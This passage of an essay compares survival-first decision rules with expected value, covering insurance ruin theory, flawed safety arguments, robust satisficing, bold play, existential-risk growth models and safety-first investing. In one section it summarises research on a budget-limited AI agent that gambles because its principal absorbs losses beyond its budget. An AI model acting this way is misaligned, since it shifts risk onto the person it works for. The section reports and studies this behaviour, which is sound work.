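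The bound makes three assumptions, and technologies with catastrophic worst cases can violate all of them.

The first assumption is that premiums exceed expected claims, which *Some applications and methods of large deviations in finance and insurance* calls the net profit assumption. *Exponential bounds for the tail probability of the supremum of an inhomogeneous random walk* (2018) explains that if this holds only on average, with some loss-making periods, the simple bound does not hold in general. The best available bound is then a similar expression multiplied by a constant, which raises the upper limit on the chance of ruin.

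The second assumption is that claims are independent and follow the same distribution. *An INAR(1) Risk Model with by-claims applied to the PFAS issue* (2026) drops this assumption for claims over PFAS, a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals, where one claim can lead to others. Its result is logarithmic, so it gives the rate at which the risk of ruin falls as the reserve grows, but no upper bound on that risk for a particular reserve.

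The third is that the claims are light-tailed, meaning that the average of e^(κ × claim) is finite for some positive κ. If the chance of a claim larger than x instead falls in proportion to 1/x², as in a Pareto distribution, no such κ exists, and doubling an already large reserve only about halves the chance of ruin. In the exponential example, doubling the reserve from $20 million to $40 million cuts the chance of ruin by a factor of about 55. An event that could kill everyone is more extreme still, because no reserve would absorb it.

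In the insurance model, the chance of survival also depends on whether lines of business are considered separately or as a group. Suppose one line collects $10 million a year and expects $11 million in claims, while another collects $10 million and expects $7 million. The first is certain to fail alone, but together they have a ρ of 0.9 and can survive indefinitely. Behme and colleagues prove that a group's ρ always lies between the lowest and highest ρ of the lines it shares in, so combining a weak line with strong ones can prevent certain ruin.

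### Whether repeated small risks make ruin certain

Taleb and colleagues argue that someone who keeps taking a tiny risk of ruin, such as 1 in 10,000, "will eventually go bust with probability 1". If the first risk seems reasonable, so does the next, which is the problem Cowen's game raised for Bankman-Fried. Taleb and colleagues conclude that people must treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if the ruin were inevitable.

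Repeating an independent risk of ruin makes ruin certain eventually if the risk stays the same, but not if it falls fast enough. For example, a gambler who starts with 10 units and has a 60% chance of winning each even-money bet of one unit has a 98.3% chance of never going broke, even over an unlimited number of bets.

It also fails when the uncertainty is about the activity itself. Suppose people think a technology has a 99% chance of being harmless and a 1% chance of carrying a 1% risk of ruin with each use. The average risk of the first use is 1 in 10,000, the same as in Taleb and colleagues' example, but repetition has a very different effect.

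| Uses | Independent risks of 1 in 10,000 | Harmless, or 1% risk per use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.99% | 99.99% |
| 100 | 99.0% | 99.4% |
| 1,000 | 90.5% | 99.0% |
| 10,000 | 36.8% | 99.0% |

The chance of survival never falls below 99%, however often people use the technology, because there is a 99% chance that it is harmless. Each safe use is also evidence that it is harmless. After 100 safe uses, the chance that it is dangerous has fallen from 1% to 0.37%.

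Taleb and colleagues reject the argument that "it was safe last time", which they compare to praising Russian roulette after one lucky pull of the trigger. They are right about short records, since ten safe uses lower the chance of danger only from 1% to 0.91%. But they accept long records, and put some risks at practically zero because the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations over 3 billion years, as it must have for anyone to be here.

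That last remark is a problem for the argument. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes an objection by Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom. Even if planets were often destroyed, the only observers would be on surviving planets, and they would see much the same record of survival as people on a safe planet. So a long record of survival, though good evidence against risks that leave witnesses, is weaker evidence against extinction.

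Taleb and colleagues also have an argument that doesn't depend on repetition. They count the harm of ruin as infinite because it lasts forever, so any chance of ruin outweighs every finite gain. But if refusing a technology leaves some background risk of ruin, refusing also has infinite expected harm, and expected value can't rank the two options. The survival rule does better here because it compares the chances of ruin directly. The assumption of infinite harm is also doubtful. If the background risk is a constant 0.1% a year, humanity can expect to survive about another 1,000 years, so the expected loss from ruin today is finite.

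Their conclusion that any genuine risk counts as inevitable has a similar defect. An annual risk of 1 in 10,000 leaves a 99.0% chance of surviving a century, while an annual risk of 1 in 10 leaves almost no chance. Treating both as inevitable ignores this difference and so gives no basis for choosing between them.

The warning about interdependence is sound for some kinds of ruin but not others. Suppose ten regions each have a 10% chance of failing. If ruin means that all ten fail, its chance is 1 in 10 billion when failures are independent and 10% when a shared cause takes down every region together. If ruin means that at least one fails, its chance is 65% with independent failures and 10% with a shared cause. Anyone estimating the danger of a widely used technology has to know which case it resembles.

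### Safety arguments that may be wrong

Someone has to supply the probabilities, and that person may have made a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg point out that when a report gives the probability of a catastrophe, the figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the soundness of the argument. The probability that a decision maker needs is:

> P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

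Suppose a report gives the risk of catastrophe as one in a billion. A reader finds the argument solid and estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance that it is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then one in a million, a thousand times the reported risk. If the catastrophe happened, a flaw in the argument would therefore be by far the most likely explanation.

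This correction can reverse a choice. Suppose the alternative is an older technology with a risk of one in ten million, and its record is so long that errors in the estimate hardly matter. The new technology's estimated risk is a hundred times lower than the older one's before the correction, but ten times higher after it.

Ord and colleagues separate errors of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin estimated the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because physics did not yet include radioactive heating, an error of theory. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model neglected the contribution of lithium-7. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 to a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric. An argument with thirty steps and a 1 in 10,000 chance of error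 at each has about a 0.3% chance of containing a mistake.

Retraction rates give a rough idea of how common serious flaws are in scientific papers. One analysis of biomedical journals estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. This is indirect evidence about safety reports, which may be checked more than ordinary papers but may also face more pressure to reach a particular answer.

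The chance of catastrophe if the argument fails is even harder to estimate. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends using such rough figures on the ground that probabilities in risk management are often imprecise, contested and based on expert judgement. When doing nothing is one of the options, waiting for better numbers is also a choice. That is a good reason to use rough figures, but also a reason to try several values and see whether the ranking of the options changes.

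Extra uncertainty could lower a moderate risk estimate as easily as raise it, but when an estimate is one in a billion, almost every other possible value is higher. One objection to the correction is that it would forbid everything, because no argument is certain. Ord and colleagues reply that a second, independent argument shrinks the error term. If each of two arguments has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Using two teams helps much less if both rely on the same theory.

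Their own argument might be flawed too, so they suppose a 90% chance that decision makers should take the report at face value after all. The risk is then about one in ten million, still a hundred times the original figure.

When people use a technology repeatedly, a flaw in the safety argument affects every use. Suppose the technology in the example above is used 10,000 times. If the argument is flawed, each use carries a 1 in 1,000 risk and ruin is almost certain, but if it is sound, the total risk is only 0.001%. Since the chance of a flaw is 0.1%, the overall chance of ruin is also about 0.1%. Treating the corrected risk of one in a million as independent for each use would instead give 1%. Repetition therefore can't raise the chance of ruin much above the chance of a flaw, as long as the total risk under a sound argument stays small. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific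 Research* (2017) applies the same limit to a particle collider.

### Choosing the most robust option

When nobody can give even a rough probability, the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim proposes choosing the option that can tolerate the largest error in its estimate and still meet the chooser's minimum requirement. He calls this robust satisficing.

Suppose a firm needs $5 million to survive. Venture A has an estimated return of $10 million with a typical error of $4 million, and Venture B an estimated return of $8 million with a typical error of $1 million. Robustness is the margin above the requirement divided by the typical error:

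> robustness = (estimate − requirement) / typical error

The estimated return is above the ruin threshold by 1.25 times the typical error for A and 3 times for B, so B is the more robust choice even though A has the higher estimate. If each return follows a normal distribution with its typical error as the standard deviation, the chance of survival is 89.4% with A and 99.9% with B.

*Lecture Notes on Robust-Satisficing Behavior* (Ben-Haim, 2020) contains a theorem that the more robust option always has the higher chance of survival if the returns on all the options have distributions of the same shape, differing only in average and spread. The chooser doesn't need to know the shape. But the ranking depends on the requirement. If the firm needs $7.5 million, A becomes the more robust venture and has the better chance of survival.

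The assumption about shape is strong for new technologies. Suppose a familiar option has a robustness of 2 and normally distributed errors, which gives a 97.7% chance of survival. A new option has a robustness of 3 but also a 5% chance of a failure far outside the usual range. Its chance of survival is at most 95%, which is lower than the familiar option's despite its higher robustness.

Ben-Haim also gives a more general result, the proxy theorem, which does not require distributions of the same shape. It mainly requires that all the uncertainty about the outcome can be expressed as a single number that the decision does not affect. The range of errors under consideration must also widen smoothly and be the same for every option.

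For example, one crop survives unless the summer is more than 4 degrees hotter than forecast, and a second survives unless the summer is more than 5 degrees hotter. The second crop is more robust. It survives every summer that the first does, so its chance of survival is at least as high, whatever the distribution of temperatures.

Now suppose the second crop fails when the summer is more than 5 degrees colder than forecast. It is still more robust than the first, because it tolerates an error of 5 degrees instead of 4. But if the summer has a 2% chance of killing the first crop and a 10% chance of killing the second, the first is more likely to survive. The theorem's conditions, as stated in the lecture notes, do not exclude this case, so the theorem needs another condition, such as requiring all the options to fail in the same direction.

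In earlier slides, *The Paradox of Choice* (2015), Ben-Haim notes that a more robust option can still fail under some conditions that a less robust one survives. If the more robust option survives under all the conditions that the other does, it is at least as safe, whatever the probabilities. Otherwise, the chooser has to estimate how likely each kind of failure is. Releasing a technology and holding it back usually fail in different ways, so robustness alone will rarely settle that choice.

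## Favourable gambles the rule refuses and unfavourable ones it accepts

A chooser who follows the survival rule refuses Cowen's game, even though playing has a higher expected value. In other situations the rule favours a gamble that lowers expected value. The difference between these cases depends mostly on what happens to a chooser who refuses to gamble.

### When refusing is safe

Suppose a gamble multiplies the value of everything the chooser has by 1 + g if it succeeds, and has a probability q of causing ruin, which is worth nothing. Refusing leaves the value at 1. Accepting has an expected value of (1 − q)(1 + g), which is above 1 when:

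> q < g/(1 + g)

If refusing is perfectly safe, the survival rule rejects any gamble whose risk of ruin, q, is above zero. The two rules therefore give different answers whenever q is between zero and g/(1 + g).

| Gain if the gamble succeeds | g | Expected value accepts any risk below |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.99% |
| 10% | 0.1 | 9.1% |
| twice as much | 1 | 50% |
| ten times as much | 9 | 90% |
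| a thousand times as much | 999 | 99.9% |

For small gains, the highest acceptable risk nearly equals the gain. Cowen's game doubles the value, so the threshold is 50%, and he set the risk just below it at 49%.

Both rules look bad at the extremes. Someone who maximises expected value accepts a 99.8% chance of ruin for a thousandfold gain, while someone who follows the strict survival rule refuses the same gain over a one-in-a-trillion chance of ruin. A defender of expected value can make the first result less extreme by measuring outcomes by their worth to the chooser. If a thousand times as much money makes life only twice as good, g is 1 and the threshold for an acceptable chance of ruin falls to 50%. The second result matters less in practice than it seems, because refusing is hardly ever perfectly safe.

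### When refusing is also dangerous

Suppose humanity faces a background risk of 0.1% a year. Its chance of surviving the next 100 years is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 90.5%. A new technology would cut the background risk to 0.02% a year and raise the chance of survival to 98.0%, but introducing it carries a one-off risk of ruin.

| Choice | Chance of surviving 100 years |
|---|---|
| refuse | 90.5% |
| accept a one-off risk of 2% | 96.1% |
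| accept a one-off risk of 7.7% | 90.5% |
| accept a one-off risk of 10% | 88.2% |

The survival rule accepts the technology at a one-off risk of 2% and refuses it at 10%. To find the break-even point, let S₀ be the chance of survival after refusing and S₁ the chance of survival for someone who has already come through the one-off risk. Accepting gives (1 − q) × S₁, so the two options are equally safe when:

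> q = 1 − S₀/S₁

Here that is 1 − 0.905/0.980, or about 7.7%. A quick approximation is to multiply the reduction in yearly risk, 0.08 percentage points, by the number of years, 100, which gives 8%.

The highest acceptable one-off risk depends heavily on how much safety the technology provides, how soon it provides it, and the time horizon. If the technology cut the background risk only to 0.08% a year, the limit would be about 2%. If it delivered the full reduction but took 20 years to do so, the limit would be 6.2%. With the full reduction from the start but a horizon of ten years, it would be 0.8%. People who want to introduce a technology have a motive to overestimate its benefits, and an inflated estimate of future safety can make a large immediate risk look acceptable.

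Background risk also affects which gambles expected value accepts. Suppose the chooser counts only what is left at the end of the century. If the technology doesn't change how well off survivors are, the two rules agree. If it makes survivors 10% better off as well as safer, expected value accepts any one-off risk below 16.1%, so the rules disagree about risks between 7.7% and 16.1%.

The third possibility is that the technology makes people safer but 10% worse off. Expected value then rejects it even if introducing it carries no risk, because 0.9 × 98.0% is 88.2%, less than the 90.5% from refusing. The survival rule still accepts it at a one-off risk of up to 7.7%. This unfavourable gamble resembles the world government in *Against Maxipok*.

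### Whether faster progress makes survival more likely

The same reasoning can apply to technology as a whole. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, model how the pace of technological development affects the chance that humanity ever causes an existential catastrophe. They add up the risk over all future time to get the cumulative risk, X. The chance of surviving forever is e^(−X), so it is above zero only if X is finite.

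In the simplest model, the yearly risk depends only on the level of technology. Faster progress can bring dangerous technology sooner, but humanity also spends less time at each level. Suppose humanity must pass through a stage with a 0.2% yearly risk before it reaches safety. If the stage lasts 100 years, the chance of getting through is 81.9%. If progress is twice as fast, the stage lasts 50 years and the chance is 90.5%. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) gives the same explanation for why faster growth can be worth a higher yearly risk.

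Stopping progress permanently keeps the yearly risk at its current level, so catastrophe eventually becomes certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its state in 1924. The yearly risk might then be lower than today's, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again. If such shocks happened often enough, one of the repeated standoffs would presumably end in catastrophe.

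This version gives no reason to expect advanced technology to be safe. If it never becomes safe enough, catastrophe is certain at any speed of development. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a planner who can give up consumption to reduce risk. As people become richer, extra consumption matters less to them and the future they could lose is worth more, so the planner gives up a larger share for safety. The yearly risk rises and then falls. They call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the economist Simon Kuznets's similar curve for inequality. Aschenbrenner found the same shape with an earlier model in *Existential risk and growth* (2020).

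The formula for the risk is:

> yearly risk = constant × A^α × x^β

A is the level of technology, measured by the most that people could consume, and x is the share of that maximum they actually consume. The main simulation sets α to 1 and β to 2. Doubling A then doubles the risk if x stays the same, and halving x cuts the risk to a quarter if A stays the same. A society that doubles its technology but keeps its consumption constant halves x, so its risk falls by half.

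Long-term survival in this model depends on two assumptions. First, β must be greater than α. Otherwise, richer societies cannot reduce the risk without giving up consumption altogether. Second, the value of extra consumption must fall faster than it does under Bernoulli's logarithm. With the logarithm, the yearly risk in the long run falls only in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow to prevent eventual catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite economic estimates that support a faster fall, but these come from ordinary decisions about money, which may be a poor guide to what a much richer society would pay for its survival.

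The simulation starts with today's risk at about 0.1% a year. The risk rises for about 25 years before it declines, and the chance of surviving forever is about 65%. A sudden leap equal to ten years of progress raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

These results are for an infinite horizon. Over shorter periods, stopping can be the better choice in the same simulation. The table gives approximate chances of survival calculated from the simulation's parameters.

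| Horizon | Technology stays at today's level | Technology keeps advancing |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 90% | 86% |
| 200 years | 81% | 78% |
| 300 years | 72% | 74% |
| 1,000 years | 34% | 66% |
| forever | 0% | 65% |

Stopping is safer over any horizon of up to nearly 300 years. The ten-year leap also raises the risk over horizons shorter than about a century, because it brings the most dangerous period closer. Someone who follows the survival rule to protect people alive today could therefore oppose faster progress, even though the same rule favours it when the aim is to protect all future generations.

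### Objections to the growth model

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum page *leopold aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth* objected that stagnation might be better if the present risk is low and the peak still ahead is very high. Suppose continued progress means a 1% annual risk for 50 years, followed by complete safety. The chance of survival is then 60.5%, and stagnation at a 0.1% annual risk is safer for about 500 years. The objection therefore holds for horizons shorter than that, but not for an infinite one, because permanent stagnation leaves no chance of surviving forever.

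Another objection is that the danger may come from introducing technologies rather than from having them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the first kind of danger transition risk and the second state risk. Suppose ten future technologies each carry a 1% risk of catastrophe when people first introduce them and no risk afterwards. The chance of surviving all ten is 90.4%, whether it takes ten years or a thousand to introduce them. Stopping after five raises the chance of survival to 95.1%. If all the danger is transition risk, stopping immediately is the safest option.

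The speed of progress affects transition risk if introducing several technologies at once makes each one more or less dangerous. Faster progress can also make people take more precautions. Some precautions cover many dangers, as when monitoring wastewater for disease warns of an outbreak from any laboratory. Others, such as protective equipment, have to be bought separately for each laboratory. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume the first kind in their formula, and they say their model is not a thorough study of transition risk.

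The planner is the most doubtful part of the model. If safety measures improve on a fixed timetable instead of responding to the danger, faster progress can be disastrous. In one of the paper's examples, safety measures multiply the risk at time t by 1/(1 + t)². If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, cumulative risk is 2 and the chance of survival is 13.5%. If it grows as (1 + t) to the power of 1.5, cumulative risk is infinite and the chance of survival is zero.

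*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) names lack of coordination as something that could prevent the shift towards safety. A commenter in the 2019 forum thread *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* described how this could happen if countries, however rich, spend money on war and dangerous technology because they fear conquest. This is a serious problem for the model because wealth makes a single planner more cautious but doesn't remove rivals' reason to take risks. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could reverse their result, but think the policy failure would have to be severe and lasting.

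In a later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest cumulative risk is typically positive and may easily be high. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary, quotes their explanation that this rate can be finite because growing faster may add transition risk. The commentary still concludes that people cannot eliminate risk by waiting and have to outrun it. This goes too far, because even if the safest growth rate is above zero, the current rate could be either too slow or too fast.

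The result is also little help in deciding whether to release a particular technology. In the model, consuming less than technology allows can mean banning dangerous production methods, so part of the fall in risk may come from people refusing to use what they have invented. In slides from January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their argument has no bearing on how strictly to regulate AI deployment at a given level of development.

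### Bold play

The survival rule accepts the most unfavourable gambles when refusing means certain ruin. Suppose a gambler has 2 units and will be ruined unless he repays a debt of 4 by the end of the evening. He can only make even-money bets with a 40% chance of winning. Each unit staked loses 0.2 units on average, so refusing to bet has the highest expected value in money, but it leaves him no chance of survival.

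If he stakes both units at once, he has a 40% chance of reaching 4. If he bets one unit at a time, two wins in a row (16%) save him and two losses in a row (36%) ruin him. One win and one loss bring him back to where he started. His chance of success is therefore:

> 0.16/(0.16 + 0.36) = 30.8%

Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage developed the theory of such problems in *How to Gamble If You Must* (1965). They showed that in an unfavourable even-money game like this one, no strategy has a better chance of reaching the target than bold play, which means staking everything, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. Under bold play, a gambler with 3 units who needs 4 stakes one. If he loses, he has 2 left and stakes both, so his chance of success is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4, or 64%. Betting one unit at a time throughout would give him a 58.5% chance.

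Bold play works in an unfavourable game because the gambler stakes less money in total. A gambler who stakes 2 units once loses 0.4 units on average. A gambler who bets one unit at a time makes, on average, about 3.8 bets before the evening ends and loses 0.77 units. When the odds are favourable, repeated betting helps the gambler, so smaller bets are better.

| Chance of winning each bet | 2 units, needs 4: stake all | One at a time | 10 units, needs 20: stake all | One at a time |
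|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 30.8% | 40% | 1.7% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 69.2% | 60% | 98.3% |

A defender of expected value can agree with the gambler's choice, since 2 units are worth nothing to someone who will be ruined for failing to pay. The two rules differ only if the expected-value calculation counts money and leaves out the harm of ruin.

The case for bold play depends on whether refusing would lead to ruin. If the creditor would accept 2 units now and the rest next month, staking everything raises the chance of ruin from little or none to 60%. Anyone who proposes a desperate gamble should first have to show that the deadline is real and that the chooser has no better option.

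### Animals short of food

A small bird in winter can face the gambler's problem every day, because it has to eat enough before dark to survive the night. David Stephens analysed this in *The Logic of Risk-Sensitive Foraging Preferences* (1981). The bird should prefer a steady source of food if its average intake is enough to last the night, but a variable source if the average is too low, since that gives it some chance of finding enough.

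Suppose two food sources each provide an average of 9 units a day. Intake from each is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 unit for the steady source and 3 for the variable one.

| Food needed to survive the night | Survival with the steady source | Survival with the variable source |
|---|---|---|
| 8 units | 84.1% | 63.1% |
| 10 units | 15.9% | 36.9% |

The chance of survival again depends on Ben-Haim's ratio of margin to spread. When the average is below the requirement, the ratio is negative, and a larger standard deviation brings it closer to zero.

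A hungry bird should even accept a lower average food supply if that improves its chance of survival. If the variable source averaged only 8 units a day and the bird needed 10, its chance of survival would be 25.2%, compared with 15.9% with the steady source.

Thomas Caraco, Steven Martindale and Thomas Whittam had already reported experiments with yellow-eyed juncos, which are small songbirds, in 1980. The birds generally preferred a constant number of seeds when they were getting enough energy, and a variable number with the same average when they were not. This closely matches the theory.

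Later evidence was more mixed. In a 1996 review, Alex Kacelnik and Melissa Bateson found that animals usually avoided variation in the amount of food, although in some studies the preference depended on how well fed they were. When the delay before food varied, animals consistently preferred the variable option. The theory does not predict this difference, so something other than the chance of survival must influence these choices, perhaps the way animals perceive and remember time. The experiments partly support the idea that animals gamble when they are short of food, but they do not show that animals generally maximise their chance of survival.

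### Gambling with other people's losses

A person or firm close to ruin may also gamble because someone else will pay for part of the loss, which economists call limited liability. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies this in an AI agent that works for a person and must stop when its budget reaches zero. The agent tries to maximise its total reward, but it can lose no more than its remaining budget.

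In one example, the agent can take a sure reward of 1 or toss a fair coin that wins or loses 10. The toss has an expected value of zero, so the sure reward is better. But if the agent has a budget of 2 and only one round left, it can lose only 2 instead of 10, so the toss is worth ½ × 10 − ½ × 2 = 4 to the agent. It tosses the coin, and if it loses, the person it works for may have to cover the other 8.

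With one round left, the agent prefers the coin to the sure reward whenever its budget is below 8. The coin becomes less attractive when more rounds remain, because ruin means losing all the later rewards. With a budget of 2, the agent does better by tossing the coin once than by taking only sure rewards if fewer than seven rounds are left, and worse if more than seven are left.

This agent is not following the survival rule, which would forbid the coin toss because the sure reward guarantees survival. The agent rejects that safe option because it doesn't bear the full loss, whereas Dubins and Savage's gambler takes a bad bet because he has no safe option.

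Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove more general versions of these results. An agent with a large enough budget chooses the action with the highest expected reward. With a small budget, it tends to protect its survival if the horizon is long and to gamble if the horizon is short. This partly supports the defender of expected value, because an agent that cares only about its total reward becomes cautious when it has a long future to lose.

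Punishing the bad outcome more heavily does not stop the gambling. If the coin's losing side meant a loss of 1,000 instead of 10, the agent with a budget of 2 would still lose only 2. The person can instead raise the reward for the safe action. In this example, a reward above 4 is enough when one round is left. This works if the safe action leads to outcomes that the dangerous one never produces. When the two actions share outcomes, the person may be unable to reward one without also rewarding the other. The proofs also assume a single resource, known probabilities and a perfectly rational agent, which few real firms or machines closely resemble.

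A firm that can cause more damage than it can pay for has the same incentive. Suppose a firm has $1 billion, and releasing a product gives it a 95% chance of gaining $2 billion and a 5% chance of causing $100 billion of damage. The firm can lose only its own $1 billion, so it expects to gain $1.85 billion. If the calculation includes all the damage, the expected result is a loss of $3.1 billion.

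Expected value gives the right answer here once it includes everyone's losses. If a firm close to bankruptcy applies the survival rule only to itself, it has a second reason to gamble, and neither reason accounts for the harm to others.

### When the rule refuses, accepts or is indifferent

In the table, q is the gamble's one-off risk of ruin. As before, S₀ is the chance of survival after refusing the gamble, and S₁ is the chance of survival after coming through the one-off risk. In the first row, the gamble adds no later risk.

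| If the chooser refuses | The rule refuses the gamble when | It accepts when | It is indifferent when |
|---|---|---|---|
| survival is certain | q is above zero | never | q is zero |
| ruin is possible | q is above 1 − S₀/S₁ | q is below 1 − S₀/S₁ | q equals 1 − S₀/S₁ |
| ruin is certain | never | the gamble gives any chance of survival | the gamble also makes ruin certain |

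## How much chance of survival to give up for a gain

People who like the survival rule but find its strict form too severe can loosen it in several ways, which sometimes lead to different choices.

### Four forms of the rule

Suppose a firm has developed a new product. It can shelve the product, sell it to a few customers or sell it to everyone. For each option, the table gives the firm's chance of surviving the next ten years and its expected profit, which already accounts for any money it would lose in a bankruptcy.

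| Option | Chance of survival | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| Shelve | 99% | $0 |
| Limited release | 99% | $10 million |
| Full release | 96% | $40 million |

If the firm cares only about survival, it rejects full release but is indifferent between the other two options. If it puts survival first and uses profit to break ties, it chooses limited release. But profit then matters only when the chances of survival are exactly equal. If shelving the product gave a 99.0001% chance of survival, the firm would shelve it and give up $10 million to reduce its risk by one in a million.

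Another form of the rule is to cap the chance of ruin and choose the most profitable option within the cap. Legal limits on accident risk often work this way. With a cap of 2%, the firm chooses limited release, and with a cap of 5% it chooses full release. Among options within the cap, a lower chance of ruin counts for nothing, so a firm with a 5% cap would choose full release even if it earned only one dollar more than limited release. A cap of 0.5% would rule out every option, including shelving the product.

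The last form is an explicit exchange rate. The firm sets a price for each percentage point of ruin risk and subtracts the cost from the expected profit:

> score = expected profit − price × chance of ruin

Full release earns $30 million more than limited release but adds 3 percentage points of risk, so it is better if avoiding each point is worth less than $10 million.

| Form of the rule | The firm's choice |
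|---|---|
| Survival alone | shelve or limited release |
| Survival first, profit to break ties | limited release |
| Cap of 2% | limited release |
| Cap of 5% | full release |
| Price of $20 million per point | limited release |
| Price of $5 million per point | full release |

### Caps and prices

Arzac (1974), in *Utility Analysis of Chance-Constrained Portfolio Selection*, argues that investors who accept expected utility theory should not use a fixed cap on the chance of ruin, because it rules out any risk above the cap, however large the gain. He relies on a result by the economist Harry Markowitz that if such investors care only about expected wealth and the chance of ruin, they must rank options by expected wealth minus a fixed penalty times the chance of ruin, which is the exchange-rate form.

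A cap can also lead a firm to choose an option that would not be best at any price. Suppose the firm could release the product in one region, with a 98% chance of survival and an expected profit of $15 million. Under a 2% cap, the firm would choose this option. But regional release is better than limited release only if the price is below $5 million per point, and better than full release only if the price is above $12.5 million.

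The firm could apparently do better by drawing lots, with a two-thirds chance of limited release and a one-third chance of full release. This also gives a 98% chance of survival but raises the expected profit to $20 million. A supporter of caps can reply that if the draw selects full release, the firm then faces a 4% risk, which breaks the cap. That reply is reasonable for a regulator, who has to approve the release that actually happens.

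Arzac notes that supporters of caps let the cap depend on how much profit it would cost. He recommends finding the best option under each possible cap before choosing one. For the firm, this would show that raising the cap from 1% to 4% is worth $30 million.

Kirk (2026), in *Continuation—Performance Decomposition in Dynamic Games with Irreversible Failure*, argues that survival must come first because the ranking of options should not depend on what value someone chooses to assign to failure. Payoffs after an irreversible failure are undefined, so anyone who calculates an expected value has to choose one. In the firm's case, a penalty of $1 billion for bankruptcy makes limited and full release equally good, while a smaller penalty makes full release better.

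The argument does not establish that conclusion. Kirk's stated conditions also allow a rule that ignores the chance of survival and compares only what the chooser would receive after surviving. That rule would accept a 99% chance of ruin if the payoff for surviving were large enough. Kirk's other result is more useful. It shows that the exchange-rate form becomes the survival-first rule as the penalty for failure grows without limit. For the three options in the table, any price above $10 million per point is high enough to give the same result as survival first.

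### The safety-first rules of Roy, Telser and Kataoka

Investors have used related rules since the 1950s. Let W be an investor's final wealth, m its mean and d the disaster level. In 1952 Roy proposed choosing the investment that does the following:

> minimise P(W < d)

Lester Telser's rule (1955) caps this probability at a level α and looks for the highest return:

> maximise m, subject to P(W < d) ≤ α

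Shinji Kataoka's rule (1963) also fixes the probability, but instead of taking the disaster level as given, it raises the floor as far as possible:

> maximise d, subject to P(W < d) ≤ α

Roy also dealt with the case where the investor knows only the mean and the standard deviation, s. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often any quantity can fall far from its mean, gives an upper bound on the chance of disaster when m is above d:

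> P(W < d) ≤ s²/(m − d)²

The bound is lowest for the investment with the highest (m − d)/s, the same ratio that Ben-Haim uses to measure robustness.

Suppose an investor has $100, sets the disaster level at $90 and caps the chance of falling below it at 5%. The three funds have normally distributed returns. The last column shows the floor that each fund has a 95% chance of exceeding.

| Fund | Mean | Standard deviation | (m − d)/s | Chance of disaster | Floor |
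|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $104 | $4 | 3.5 | 0.02% | $97.4 |
| B | $114 | $8 | 3 | 0.13% | $100.8 |
| C | $125 | $20 | 1.75 | 4.0% | $92.1 |

Roy's rule selects A, Telser's selects C and Kataoka's selects B. All three rules put safety first in some sense, but only Roy's minimises the chance of disaster at the level the investor started with.

The assumption of normal returns matters a great deal. Without it, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only that the chance of disaster is at most 8% for A, 11% for B and 33% for C, so an investor who wanted a guaranteed risk below 5% could not buy any of them.

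Roy's ratio can also fall when an investment gets better. Suppose a disaster is any payment below $90. An investment that pays $100 or $110 with equal odds has a ratio of 3. If the higher payment rises to $200, the ratio falls to 1.2 because the standard deviation grows faster than the mean, even though the investment never pays less than before and still cannot cause a disaster. *Safety Third* (Pav, 2015) adapts Roy's rule to returns that are not normally distributed by accounting for the shape of the distribution as well as its mean and spread. Under the adapted rule, improving some outcomes without worsening any never makes an investment less attractive.

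*Roy's Safety‐First Portfolio Principle in Financial Risk Management of Disastrous Events* (Chiu, Wong and Li, 2012) requires expected wealth to be at least the disaster level. Without this condition, Roy's rule can favour the most volatile investment, because when expected wealth is below the disaster level, more volatility can raise the chance of ending above it. A hungry bird prefers a variable source of food for the same reason.

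### Whether a tiny risk should rule out any gain

The main practical objection to the strict rule is that it could rule out an enormous gain to avoid a tiny risk. The firm that gives up $10 million to reduce its risk by one in a million would have to make the same choice if the gain were $10 billion.

One reply is that gains can often be used to improve safety. If adding the $10 million to the firm's reserve lowers its chance of ruin by more than one in a million, even the strict rule favours limited release. A larger reserve also made the insurer in the earlier example much safer. This reply is strong for a firm or a poor country, but it fails when nobody can use the gain to improve safety.

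Another reply is to treat very small differences in survival as ties. Nobody can estimate a firm's chance of survival to within one in a million, so basing a decision on such a difference is odd. But a firm that ignores a one-in-a-million risk 10,000 times lowers its chance of survival by about one percentage point, so it still needs a cap on the total risk it ignores over the horizon.

### De Finetti's objection

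The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti raised a related problem for insurers in 1957. *Optimality Results for Dividend Problems in Insurance*, by Albrecher and Thonhauser, explains that in the standard model, the surplus of an insurer that never goes bankrupt grows without limit. Every dividend makes ruin more likely, so an insurer that cares only about avoiding ruin never pays one.

Real companies do pay dividends, which also makes the usual estimates of the chance of ruin too low. *Optimal periodic dividend strategies for spectrally negative Lévy processes* (2020) makes this point in describing de Finetti's criticism. For example, the 1.5% chance of ruin calculated earlier for an insurer with $20 million in reserve is correct only if the insurer never pays dividends.

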